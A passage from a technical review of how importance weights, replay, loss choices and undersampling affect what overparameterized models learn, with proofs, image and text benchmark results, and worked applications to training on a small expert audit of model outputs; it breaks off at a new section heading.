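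The effects of the weights should also fade sooner with Adam than with gradient descent. Baek and colleagues show that full-batch Adam eventually behaves like sign descent, which moves each parameter by the learning rate however small the gradient is. The margins then grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm. In the two-point example, sign descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 brings the boundary to −0.15 after 100,000 steps, while plain gradient descent with the same learning rate needs about 24 million. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence in polynomial time for many learning-rate schedules. Their proof leaves out the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Adam would eventually behave like gradient descent.

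Replay and reweighting can behave differently when batches are small. Baek and colleagues proved that when Adam uses one example per step, its limit depends on the data. In their approximation, Adam divides each step by the square root of the sum of the examples' squared gradients. If an example has gradient g, 20 copies add 20g² to this sum, while a weight of 20 adds 400g², so the two methods follow different equations even though their average gradient is the same. The formula suggests that copies could have a lasting effect where weights would not, because a weight still only shifts the margin while copies change the divisor. This is an inference, not one of their theorems. In the two-point example, the effect of replay fades even with one example per step, because they proved that the limit is the ordinary max-margin solution when all features of an example have the same size.

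### What weights do on the way

Xu and colleagues asked what weights still do before training reaches the limit. For linear models on separable data, they bound the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction by a multiple of

(ln n + D + M) / (γ · ln t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest possible margin, and M limits how large or small the weights can be. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the weights, scaled to add up to one, differ from the support vectors' shares in the max-margin solution. In the two-point example each support vector has a share of one half, so equal weights give D = 0 and weights of 20 to 1 give D = 0.85. The unequal weights therefore slow the approach to the limit, which helps someone who wants the weight of an audit to last.

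The bound is too loose for planning. M has to be at least 21 in this example, which is far larger than the 0.85. The proof in the appendix also bounds the square of the distance, so the version with D only supports a rate of 1/√(ln t). A separate argument there gives the faster rate of 1/ln t, which matches the two-point example, but that argument doesn't include D.

Xu and colleagues prove a result for homogeneous neural networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Bias terms (constants added inside the network) break this property. The proof also assumes that the network separates the data at some point in training and that training includes a very weak penalty on large parameters. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the smallest scaled margin approaches the largest possible value, whatever the importance weights. Soudry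 and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks can have many max-margin solutions, so equal margins don't guarantee equal predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether two networks trained with different importance weights would label new examples the same way, which is what Byrd and Lipton measured.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error on a target population that differs from the training population. One part of the bound is the importance-weighted share of training examples with margins below some threshold. The other part grows with the difference between the populations and shrinks as the threshold and the number of examples increase. Once a network fits all its data, we can set the threshold at the smallest training margin, and the first part disappears. The weights can then affect the bound only through the size of the margin when training stops.

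For the audit that favored flagged outputs, the population difference follows from the weights, 0.2 and 1.8. Their squares average 1.64 over the audited outputs, which makes the second part of the bound √1.64, or about 1.28, times as large as for a uniform audit. The evaluator would need 64% more audits to make up for this. The penalty comes from the audit design, so training longer doesn't remove it.

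If a linear model can't separate all the data, Xu and colleagues divide the examples into a separable part and an inseparable part. The parameters that handle the inseparable part converge to finite values that depend on the importance weights. They converge at a rate of about (ln t)²/t, much faster than the separable part approaches its limit.

### Squared loss and weights that change during training

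Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to weights that change at every step, including those in methods like group DRO. With squared loss, the parameters don't grow forever, because a model can reach zero loss at finite values, but the weights' effect still fades for a different reason.

In a linear model, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but every step is still a combination of the inputs. Suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0) and must learn to output 2 for the input (1, 1). The settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) would both fit, but training can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it ends at (1, 1) with any weight. Zhai and colleagues proved the general case for inputs that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many parameters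 as examples. Training can then reach only one setting that fits every example, so it ends there under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero. With fixed weights, the errors shrink by a roughly constant factor per step, so the effect of the weights fades much faster than with cross-entropy.

This theorem also covers replay in small batches. A batch gives the absent examples weight zero for that step, and the theorem holds for any weights as long as the loss on every example goes to zero. Permanently deleting examples breaks this condition, because nothing forces the model to fit them.

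Zhai and colleagues then proved a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss. Such a network can fit its data while its parameters barely move, so it behaves almost like a linear model. They assume a fully connected network, a small learning rate and importance weights that converge to positive values. Under these assumptions, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' outputs on any new example shrinks to zero as the width grows, at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Halving this bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

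For cross-entropy loss, the proof covers only linear models. The parameters grow without limit, so a wide network eventually stops behaving like a linear model and the argument fails. The analysis of wide networks therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. If the network still fits the training data almost perfectly, its predictions on new examples are close to those of a model trained without importance weights. In a test on six handwritten digits with squared loss, the weighted and unweighted models reached the same parameters when the penalty coefficient was 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the models differed, but they no longer fitted the data.

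### Which assumptions hold for large language models

None of these theorems fully applies to a large language model, but some of their assumptions come close in particular kinds of training.

| Assumption | Large language models |
|---|---|
| Linear, homogeneous or extremely wide model | Attention layers aren't homogeneous. The linear theorems apply if the trainer freezes everything except the last layer. |
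| Perfect fit to the training data | Possible with a few hundred expert labels and many epochs, but unlikely in pretraining |
| Training without end | Fine-tuning usually lasts a few epochs |
| No regularization | Trainers often penalize large parameters or distance from the starting model |
| Plain gradient descent | Trainers mostly use Adam or a variant of it |

The most important assumption in these proofs is that the model fits its training data perfectly. A model that reads trillions of words of varied text once can't do this, so the theory gives no reason to expect the effect of importance weights to fade. Doubling one language model's loss on mathematics still raised its math scores at the end of training, which agrees with this. By contrast, a model fine-tuned for many epochs on 500 expert verdicts has enough parameters to memorize them all, and Adam could then make the weights' effect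 fade faster than gradient descent would.

Even then, the effect of the weights fades slowly. When a model gives the expert's verdict a probability of 99.9%, its margin is about 6.9, and the shift from a weight of 20 is still 43% of that. The wide-network theorems are less useful here because they cover networks whose parameters barely move. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such networks may not represent ordinary ones, and fine-tuning a language model often changes its behavior a great deal.

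The theory does not cover reinforcement learning on fresh outputs. The model has no fixed set of examples to fit, and a reward of −19 for a caught bad output lowers the probability of that output instead of raising the margin of a correct label. As long as the model keeps producing bad outputs, new audits keep catching some of them, and each catch lowers their probability further.

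## Loss functions and regularization that keep the weight's effect

The proofs that weights fade for linear classifiers assume a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading to this exponential tail and not to the size of the network. They show that weights can permanently change an interpolating classifier, which fits every training example, if the tail of the loss falls more slowly. The exponential tail explains the fading with cross-entropy, but it can't be the only cause of fading, because Zhai and colleagues proved that weights also fade with squared loss.

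### A loss with a slower tail

For an example with margin m, the polynomially-tailed loss of Wang and colleagues is

1/(m − (β − 1))^α for m ≥ β.

Below β, the trainer can use any decreasing function, such as a rescaled cross-entropy, that keeps the whole loss convex and differentiable. The parameter α > 0 sets how fast the tail falls, and β sets where it starts. With α = β = 1, the tail is 1/m.

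Under cross-entropy, the gradients of two examples with margins of 10 and 20 differ by a factor of about 22,000. The loss 1/m reduces this factor to 4 because its gradient shrinks as 1/m², and the factor stays at 4 when all the parameters double. A weight of 20 on the example with the larger margin more than makes up for this difference.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to the direction that minimizes the sum of wᵢ/mᵢ^α over the training examples. Here wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin when the parameter vector has length one. The weights affect the limit because they remain in the sum, but the starting point, β and the shape of the loss below β don't affect it.

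In the two-point example, the loss becomes 20/(a + b) + 1/(a − b) once both margins are in the tail. A margin m then grows at a rate of 40/m² for the positive example and 2/m² for the negative one, so the two margins soon approach the cube roots of 120t and 6t. Their ratio is the cube root of 20, about 2.7, which puts the boundary at (1 − 2.7)/(1 + 2.7), or −0.46.

| Time t | Boundary with exponential loss | Boundary with loss 1/m |
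|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.09 | −0.46 |

Replaying the positive example 20 times gives the same total loss, so in full-batch training the effect of replay lasts here too.

A weight of 20 gives a margin ratio of only 2.7, and a ratio of 20 requires a weight of 20³, or 8,000. Wang and colleagues found the same cubic scaling in a more realistic model with two unbalanced classes, a balanced test set and far more features than examples. Let τ be the number of common-class examples for each rare-class example. For α = 1, they prove that test error is low when the rare class's weight is between τ³/2 and 2τ³. In the same model, the max-margin solution has a test error of at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough. In a simulation with a million features and 100 examples, a weight of τ³ gave the lowest error at every imbalance, while the usual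 weight of τ did well only when the imbalance was small.

### Tests on images

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on two unbalanced image sets, with ten seeds for each setting. The first had 4,000 cats and 400 dogs, and for it they used the same type of network as Byrd and Lipton. The second was a 2% sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Its four groups, formed by hair color and sex, ranged from 33 to 1,446 pictures. The test sets were balanced. Training continued past the point where the networks fitted every training picture, except in the rows with early stopping.

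| Weights | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Usual | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Raised to a power (1.5 for cats and dogs, 2 for CelebA) | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Usual, with early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

Weights improved accuracy at the end of training only when the loss had a polynomial tail, as the theory predicts. But on cats and dogs, that loss with the usual weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy. On CelebA, ordinary weighted cross-entropy with early stopping beat every network in this comparison that trained to the end.

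The polynomially tailed loss reached 67.3% on cats and dogs with α = 2 and cubed weights, the best of 25 combinations of α and the power of the weights. On CelebA, tuning raised its worst-group accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Removing pictures from the larger groups gave 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

### Why a penalty or an early stop preserves the weight

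Under cross-entropy, an importance weight w shifts the margin by ln w, and this shift becomes negligible only because the margins grow without limit. L2 regularization and early stopping both keep the margins finite, so the weight still has an effect.

If we add the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the exponential loss in the two-point example, each margin m satisfies m·e^m = 2w/λ at the minimum.

| Penalty λ | Margin of the positive example (w = 20) | Margin of the negative example (w = 1) | Difference | Boundary |
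|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 1.84 | −0.52 |
| 0.001 | 8.46 | 5.84 | 2.62 | −0.18 |
| 0.00001 | 12.66 | 9.91 | 2.75 | −0.12 |

These boundaries are permanent, because the penalized loss has a minimum at finite parameters. But with the same weight of 20, the boundary varies greatly with λ. If the trainer halves the audit rate, the weight doubles to 40, which at λ = 0.001 moves the boundary only from −0.18 to −0.22. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.001 moves it much more. This is why Byrd and Lipton found the penalty an unsatisfactory remedy.

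Early stopping works the same way, with training time in place of the penalty. Without a penalty, stopping at about t = 390 gives the same boundary as training to the end with λ = 0.001. The audit rate doesn't determine the penalty or the stopping time, so a trainer has to choose both by testing on held-out data.

### Adding a constant to the score

Logit adjustment changes the scores inside the loss instead of multiplying the loss. For two classes, the loss on an example becomes ln(1 + e^(ι − m)), where m is the margin and ι is a constant for the example's class or group. At large margins this is almost exactly e^ι · e^(−m), so a shift of ln 20, or about 3.0, is equivalent to a weight of 20, and its effect fades in the same way. The methods differ early in training, when an example is still on the wrong side of the boundary. A weight of 20 can then make the gradient with respect to the score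 as large as 20, while the gradient of the shifted loss never exceeds 1.

For unbalanced classes, the rule is to set the shift ι to the logarithm of the imbalance. This makes the loss "consistent", meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it gives the classifier with the lowest class-balanced error. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) shows that multiplying this shift by any factor other than 1 breaks the guarantee. *Class-attribute Priors* (2024) describes a family of consistent losses that split the correction between a weight and a shift, so a weight of 20 could be replaced by a weight of 4 and a shift of ln 5. But consistency doesn't help a network that has memorized a small dataset. On cats and dogs, Wang and colleagues got the best result, 66.9%, by multiplying the shift by 3. At an imbalance of 10:1, that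 amounts to a weight of 1,000, whose effect presumably takes much longer to fade.

A trainer can also shift the scores after training. The rule in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) is to subtract the logarithm of each class's share in training and add the logarithm of its share in the target population. If the audit favors flagged outputs, about 39 of the 500 audited outputs are bad, compared with 200 of all 10,000. The odds of a bad output are then 4.1 times too high, so the trainer would subtract ln 4.1, or 1.4, from the score for "bad". This assumes that the bad outputs in the audit resemble bad outputs in general, but 96% of the audited bad outputs were flagged, compared with 75% of all bad outputs. The rule also requires well-calibrated probabilities, which are rare in networks trained far past a perfect fit. A uniform audit needs no correction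 because its class proportions are already right on average.

Training cannot undo a shift made after it ends, but the shift moves the boundary less as the scores grow. In the two-point example with equal weights, a shift of 3.0 moves the boundary by 0.56 if training stopped at t = 100 and by 0.21 if it stopped at t = 1,000,000. Mor and Carmon avoid this problem by scaling the smallest margin to one before they shift. In the high-dimensional limit, they find that the best shift is proportional to the class size, not to its logarithm. When they fine-tuned an image network on three unbalanced datasets, this rule did slightly better than the logarithmic rule on one and worse on the other two.

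### Multiplying the score

Multiplying the margin inside the loss has a permanent effect. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine all three kinds of correction in the vector-scaling loss,

ω · ln(1 + e^(ι − Δm)),

where ω is a weight, ι a shift and Δ a factor that multiplies the margin. They prove that, for linear models on separable data, ω and ι drop out as the allowed length of the parameter vector grows without limit. The Δs remain and set the ratio of the margins. If the positive example in the two-point case has Δ = 1/20 and the negative one has Δ = 1, the positive example must end with 20 times the margin of the other, and the boundary converges to −0.90.

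A small Δ also shrinks an example's gradient at the start of training, as a weight of 1/20 would, which is the opposite of what the trainer wants. The shift can compensate. In one test on CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, a network trained with only the multiplicative factors fit about 93% of the training set after 200 epochs, and adding shifts raised this to 97%. After 300 epochs, the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy, as expected if the shifts matter only early in training.

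The results on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds are often misleading, also agree with the theorem. The smallest group made up 1.2% of the training set. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with plain cross-entropy, 70.1% with shifts alone, 75.4% with factors alone and 76.7% with both. Kini and colleagues did not tune the settings for this test, but for CIFAR they tuned on the same balanced set they used for the final scores, so those scores are probably too high.

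Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, use the multiplicative factor alone and extend the theory to homogeneous networks. They prove that training approaches a solution in which each group's margin is at least the inverse of its factor, though this solution may be only locally optimal. For unbalanced classes, they show that the factor should be proportional to the square root of the class size, because this minimizes a bound on the error of the worst class. Consistent with this rule, an exponent of about 0.5 worked best on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images with an imbalance of 100:1.

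With several classes, the trainer can scale all of an example's scores by the factor of its own class, or scale each class's score by that class's factor. On CIFAR-10 with 100:1 class imbalance, Lu and colleagues got 25.9% accuracy on the worst class with the first method and 57.2% with the second, compared with 21.5% for plain cross-entropy. Mor and Carmon reach the opposite conclusion in theory, since scaling each class's score has no effect on the final solution with two classes and can fail badly with more.

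In an audit, only scaling by example is possible, because whether an expert checked an output is a property of the example, not of its label. Scaling by example has worked well for groups that cut across labels. On the full CelebA set, Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with scaling, 82.1% with weights and 41.1% with plain cross-entropy. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs on which they fine-tuned BERT, the accuracies were 75.9%, 64.8% and 65.7%, respectively. They conclude that in such cases the scaling factor depends on how hard the task is, so the trainer has to tune it by hand.

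### What a 5% audit rate implies

If we treat 1/p as the imbalance ratio, we can apply each of these rules to the audit with p = 5% and compare the resulting boundaries in the two-point example.

| Method | Setting derived from p | Value at 5% | Final boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | Weight 1/p | 20 | 0 |
| Additive shift during training | ln(1/p) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Weighted cross-entropy with L2 penalty or early stopping | Weight 1/p, no rule for the penalty or stopping time | 20 | Between 0 and −0.90 |
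| Loss 1/m, usual weight | Weight 1/p | 20 | −0.46 |
| Loss 1/m, cubed weight | Weight 1/p³ | 8,000 | −0.90 |
| Importance tempering, square-root rule | Margin ratio √(1/p) | 4.5 | −0.63 |
| Vector scaling, factors equal to group shares | Margin ratio of about 1/p | 20 | −0.90 |

The last rule comes from Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. They prove that a linear model has a low worst-group error if each factor is between half and twice its group's share of the data and the shifts compensate for the small gradients at the start of training. The proof holds for any degree of imbalance, but it assumes that the data come from a particular mixture of normal distributions and have far more features than examples.

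All these rules are designed for low error on the worst group or on a balanced test set, whereas the audit weight of 20 is meant to keep the loss estimate unbiased. No known rule converts that goal into a ratio of margins, so a trainer would have to choose the ratio using held-out expert labels. If the trainer holds out 100 of the 500 audited outputs, only about two of them will be bad.

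## Experiments that compare repeating examples with removing them

Resampling changes the training set and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The proofs for linear models imply that repeating examples leads to the same final decision boundary as weighting them, while removing examples can change that boundary. Since 2020, several research groups have compared these methods in large networks, but under conflicting names.

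### A key to the names

The word "reweighting" causes the most confusion. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use it for multiplying the loss. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, use it for drawing some examples more often, which is replay. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, avoid the word. "Resampling" can be just as confusing, since *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models on data from new sources, uses it only for removing examples.

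| Source | Replay | Undersampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | – | subsampling | reweighting |
| Idrissi and colleagues | reweighting (RWY, RWG) | subsampling (SUBY, SUBG) | – |
| LaBonte and colleagues | upsampling | subsetting | upweighting |
| *DeconDTN-Toolkit* | – | re-sampling | re-weighting |
| Stromberg and colleagues | – | downsampling | loss weighting |

Idrissi and colleagues end a method's abbreviation with Y if the method balances the classes and with G if it balances the groups.

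### Larger networks and the number of memorized examples

These experiments use data with a misleading feature. In the CelebA hair-color task, only 1,387 of the 24,267 training images of blond people show men, so a network can do well on most pictures by treating men as not blond. In Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds appear on a land background. Each combination of label and misleading feature is a group, and the researchers report the accuracy or error on the group where the network does worst.

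Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size and divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. On CelebA, they used a small image network and varied its width from 1 to 96, and on Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a frozen image network. The average error fell as the models grew, but the worst-group error rose. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network, which could not fit all its training pictures, and more than 60% for networks that fitted every picture. On Waterbirds, it rose from 26.6% for the best small model to at least 42.4% for models that fitted everything. Without weights, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size, so the weights clearly helped only the small models.

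They then cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. This time, the worst-group error fell as the models grew. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained with importance weights had almost the same average error, 11.3%, even though it used all the pictures.

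Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by counting the examples that a network has to memorize. Suppose 300 of 3,000 bird pictures have a misleading background, and the bird's shape points to the wrong label in 16% of all pictures, which is the share expected when the noise in a normally distributed feature is as large as its signal. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 300 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize about 480. Memorizing an example takes larger parameters, and training tends toward the solution with the smallest parameters that still fits every example, so the network relies on the background.

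Neither repeating the 300 exceptions nor multiplying their loss changes these counts. If the trainer instead cuts the other 2,700 pictures to 300, the background rule still has 300 exceptions but the bird rule has only about 96, so the network does better by relying on the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a precise version of this for linear classifiers. With enough noise features, the max-margin solution has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a weighted model without noise features has an error of less than 1/4. The proof assumes at least 100 exceptions and at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, so it covers only datasets of about 200,000 examples or more. Simulations with 3,000 examples support the explanation under milder conditions. In these simulations, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error when the groups were equally large or when the misleading feature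 carried no information. They note that real networks may prefer a misleading feature for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason removing examples can help a max-margin classifier. The classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When a group's distribution has heavy tails, meaning that values far from the average are fairly common, a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples. Removing examples until the groups are the same size evens out these extremes, which repeating the rare examples can't do.

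### Similar results with careful tuning

Idrissi and colleagues compared replay and undersampling on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, two sentences are more likely to contradict each other when there is a negation word. In CivilComments, the network labels online comments as toxic or not, and the misleading feature is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with five runs each, then chose the settings and the stopping epoch by the worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

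| Dataset | Training examples | Left after undersampling the groups | Accuracy without balancing | Accuracy with group replay | Accuracy with group undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 50,924 | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

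Worst-group accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points between replay and undersampling, which is within the spread between runs. If a trainer can tune this thoroughly, the choice between them hardly matters for the worst group.

The methods differed much more when Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty on large parameters and no early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy then fell by 12 points with group replay but by only 1.5 points with group undersampling. Accuracy peaked early and then declined with replay, but stayed more stable through long training with undersampling. Consistent with this, replay did best on Waterbirds with a very strong penalty and an average of 3 epochs, while undersampling did best with a weaker penalty and 175 epochs. Undersampling also took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for replay. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying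 undersampling first.

They suggest that replay with early stopping works partly because it resembles undersampling. After k random draws from a group of N examples, the network has seen N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k) different ones on average, so a short run misses part of the larger groups. They calculate that on CelebA the network has seen 44% of the majority examples after three epochs. But if an epoch has as many draws as the training set has pictures, the formula gives about 43% for the largest group after one epoch and 82% after three, so the resemblance is probably weaker than they suggest.

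Balancing only the classes worked less well. Class undersampling averaged 69.6%, below the 73.5% without any balancing, and reached just 51.2% on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class undersampling because it can remove most of the examples in an already small group.

### The late collapse under replay and reweighting

LaBonte and colleagues studied class balancing in more detail, because trainers often don't have group labels. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.71 to 1 in CelebA and 7.85 to 1 in CivilComments. They used standard settings and three seeds, and trained without early stopping until the loss was about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two datasets. On CelebA, this took about three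 times as many steps as usual.

On CelebA and CivilComments, the two most imbalanced datasets, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both replay and reweighting. Without extensive tuning, both methods could end up no better than training without balancing. Stopping early at a well-chosen point seemed to prevent most of the drop in accuracy. Two other families of image networks showed the same collapse on CelebA.

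The effect of undersampling, by contrast, depended on which class contained the smallest groups. In CelebA, the rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Cutting the non-blond pictures to 24,267 keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. Undersampling was the best method there, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 leaves only about 56 of these, and worst-group accuracy fell. Balancing the groups instead of the classes avoids this problem but requires group labels.

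This account doesn't explain the poor result that Idrissi and colleagues got on CivilComments. Both of the smallest groups there belong to the toxic class, and undersampling removes no examples from that class.

### Why the collapse happens

LaBonte and colleagues conjecture that the network overfits to the rarest group in the smaller class, because replay draws each of its examples far more often and reweighting gives each one far more weight. They leave the theory to future work.

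Some evidence suggests that the collapse has a more complicated cause. Replay and undersampling both balance the classes, so a batch of 32 CelebA pictures contains about 16 of blond people under either method, drawn from the same 24,267 pictures. Each blond picture appears equally often per step, yet only replay led to a collapse. Replay draws the other 16 pictures from 138,503 non-blond ones, while undersampling draws them from 24,267. An undersampled epoch also has fewer steps, so a network trained for the same number of epochs sees each blond picture fewer times in total. Separating these causes would require comparing the methods after the same number of steps.

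Overfitting and a fading effect of the weights may both have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Fading is plausible because the accuracy fell to about the level of unbalanced training. By a rough estimate, though, the weights should still have had some effect on CelebA, since a loss of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of about 6.9, and a weight of 5.71 shifts the margin by 1.7, or a quarter of that.

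Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, repeated the comparison with balanced groups instead of classes, again with three seeds. Replay and reweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments as before. On MultiNLI, whose largest group is 44 times the size of its smallest, only reweighting collapsed. Reweighting also caused a mild decline on Waterbirds. The two methods can therefore differ in practice even though they have the same expected gradient. Group undersampling did well on Waterbirds, as expected, because it doesn't cut the small group of landbirds on water more than any other group.

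These experiments all use classifiers. For generative language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that repeating selected examples during fine-tuning on math problems improved scores on several math tests, including tests whose problems differ from the training data. The method selects examples by how their loss changes while a much smaller model trains. The main comparison is between fine-tuning with and without the repetitions, at the best checkpoint from the last epochs, so it can't show whether removing examples would have worked better or how long the gain would last.

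### Combining removal with repetition

LaBonte and colleagues also tested a method they call mixture balancing. It removes examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then makes up the remaining difference by replay. A ratio of 1 to 1 gives pure undersampling, and the original ratio gives pure replay.

On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 worked best. It keeps 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, including about 111 of the 184 on water, and training then draws each waterbird twice as often as each remaining landbird. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for replay, a small gap for an average of three runs. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 worked best, with 77.6%. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but didn't beat undersampling.

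In a further test, they kept all the data and changed only how often training drew each class, for example drawing two examples of the larger class for each one of the smaller. This did worse than the mixture, so removing examples seems to matter in itself. They chose the ratio using validation data with group labels, but choosing it by performance on the worst class gave the same ratios.

LaBonte and colleagues also trained networks with 3 to 101 million parameters. With the right kind of balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but without balancing or with the wrong kind, increasing the size often made no difference or lowered accuracy on the worst group. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for undersampling.

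### What removal means for an audit

None of these experiments involves an audit, but the counting argument can be applied to one. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the expert checked 500 and found 10 bad. If the cheap check labels every output as good, about 190 of the 9,500 unaudited outputs are bad but labeled good. A network that follows the cheap check then has to memorize only the 10 expert labels that contradict it, while a network that learns the expert's standard has to memorize the roughly 190 wrong labels.

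| Training set | Expert labels that contradict the cheap check | Wrong cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs once each | 10 | 190 |
| Audited outputs repeated 20 times | 10, in 200 rows | 190 |
| 475 unaudited outputs kept | 10 | about 10 |
| All unaudited outputs removed | 10 | 0 |

In a small model that can't memorize, the 200 replayed rows would slightly outweigh the 190 wrong labels. A network that can memorize has only 10 different exceptions to store, so even with replay, far more distinct examples support the cheap check's standard. Removing unaudited outputs leaves fewer wrong labels to fit. But keeping 475 of those outputs only makes the number of wrong labels equal to the number of exceptions, and the cheap standard is probably easier to learn, so a trainer might have to remove more. The removal also has to be permanent, as it was in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues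 and by LaBonte and colleagues, because drawing a new set every epoch would eventually bring back nearly all 190 wrong labels.

Removing examples loses the information in them. Going from 9,500 unaudited outputs to 475 removes about 180 wrong labels and about 8,845 correct ones. If 100 of the unaudited outputs come from some unusual kind of task, only about 5 of them remain, the same problem as with the landbirds on water. In the image experiments, average error was higher with undersampling. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' best unbalanced network had an average error of 4.6%, compared with 11.1% for the undersampled one. Hill and colleagues also found that undersampling consistently lowered average accuracy, which they attribute to the lack of data.

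Stromberg and colleagues calculate how undersampling affects the error of a last layer that can't fit all its data. If the rare class makes up a share π of the data, undersampling multiplies the number of features per example by 1/(2π), or by 10 when the share is 5%. For a rare class of 20%, one feature for every five examples, and class centers two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formulas give an error on each class of 9.1% with undersampling and 5.5% with the best weight. Undersampling is therefore the worse choice when the model can't fit its data.

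A trainer can avoid some of the loss by training most of the network on the cheap labels and the last layer on the expert labels. Hill and colleagues first trained a whole network, then retrained only its last layer on held-out examples with balanced classes. On CelebA, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a network that had done very poorly under reweighting to about the level of the best undersampled network. The last layer also approached the max-margin solution very slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps, so importance weights applied when training that layer should lose their effect slowly too. For the audit, the trainer would have to keep the 500 audited outputs out of the first stage. The method also depends on the network having learned features that distinguish bad outputs from good ones, and the last layer would have only 10 bad outputs to learn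 from.

Mixture balancing would discard less. The trainer could keep 1,900 unaudited outputs and repeat each audited one 4 times. An audited output would then again count 20 times as much as an unaudited one did in the original set. About 38 wrong cheap labels would remain against the 10 expert labels, which is better than 190 but still favors the cheap check.

Whatever the mixture, the trainer should repeat all the audited outputs, not just the bad ones. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), on a heart-failure algorithm, cites findings that repeating the cases with a rare outcome makes models overestimate its risk. Repeating only the 10 bad outputs 20 times would raise their share of the audited rows from 2% to 29%, and the model would then classify far too many outputs as bad.

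## Why one large weighted step differs from many small ones

Reweighting and replay have the same expected gradient at any fixed parameters, but training changes the parameters at every step. When an example appears 20 times, the trainer computes a new gradient each time, using the parameters as updated so far. With a weight of 20, the trainer computes one gradient and takes a step 20 times as large.

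### One example with squared loss

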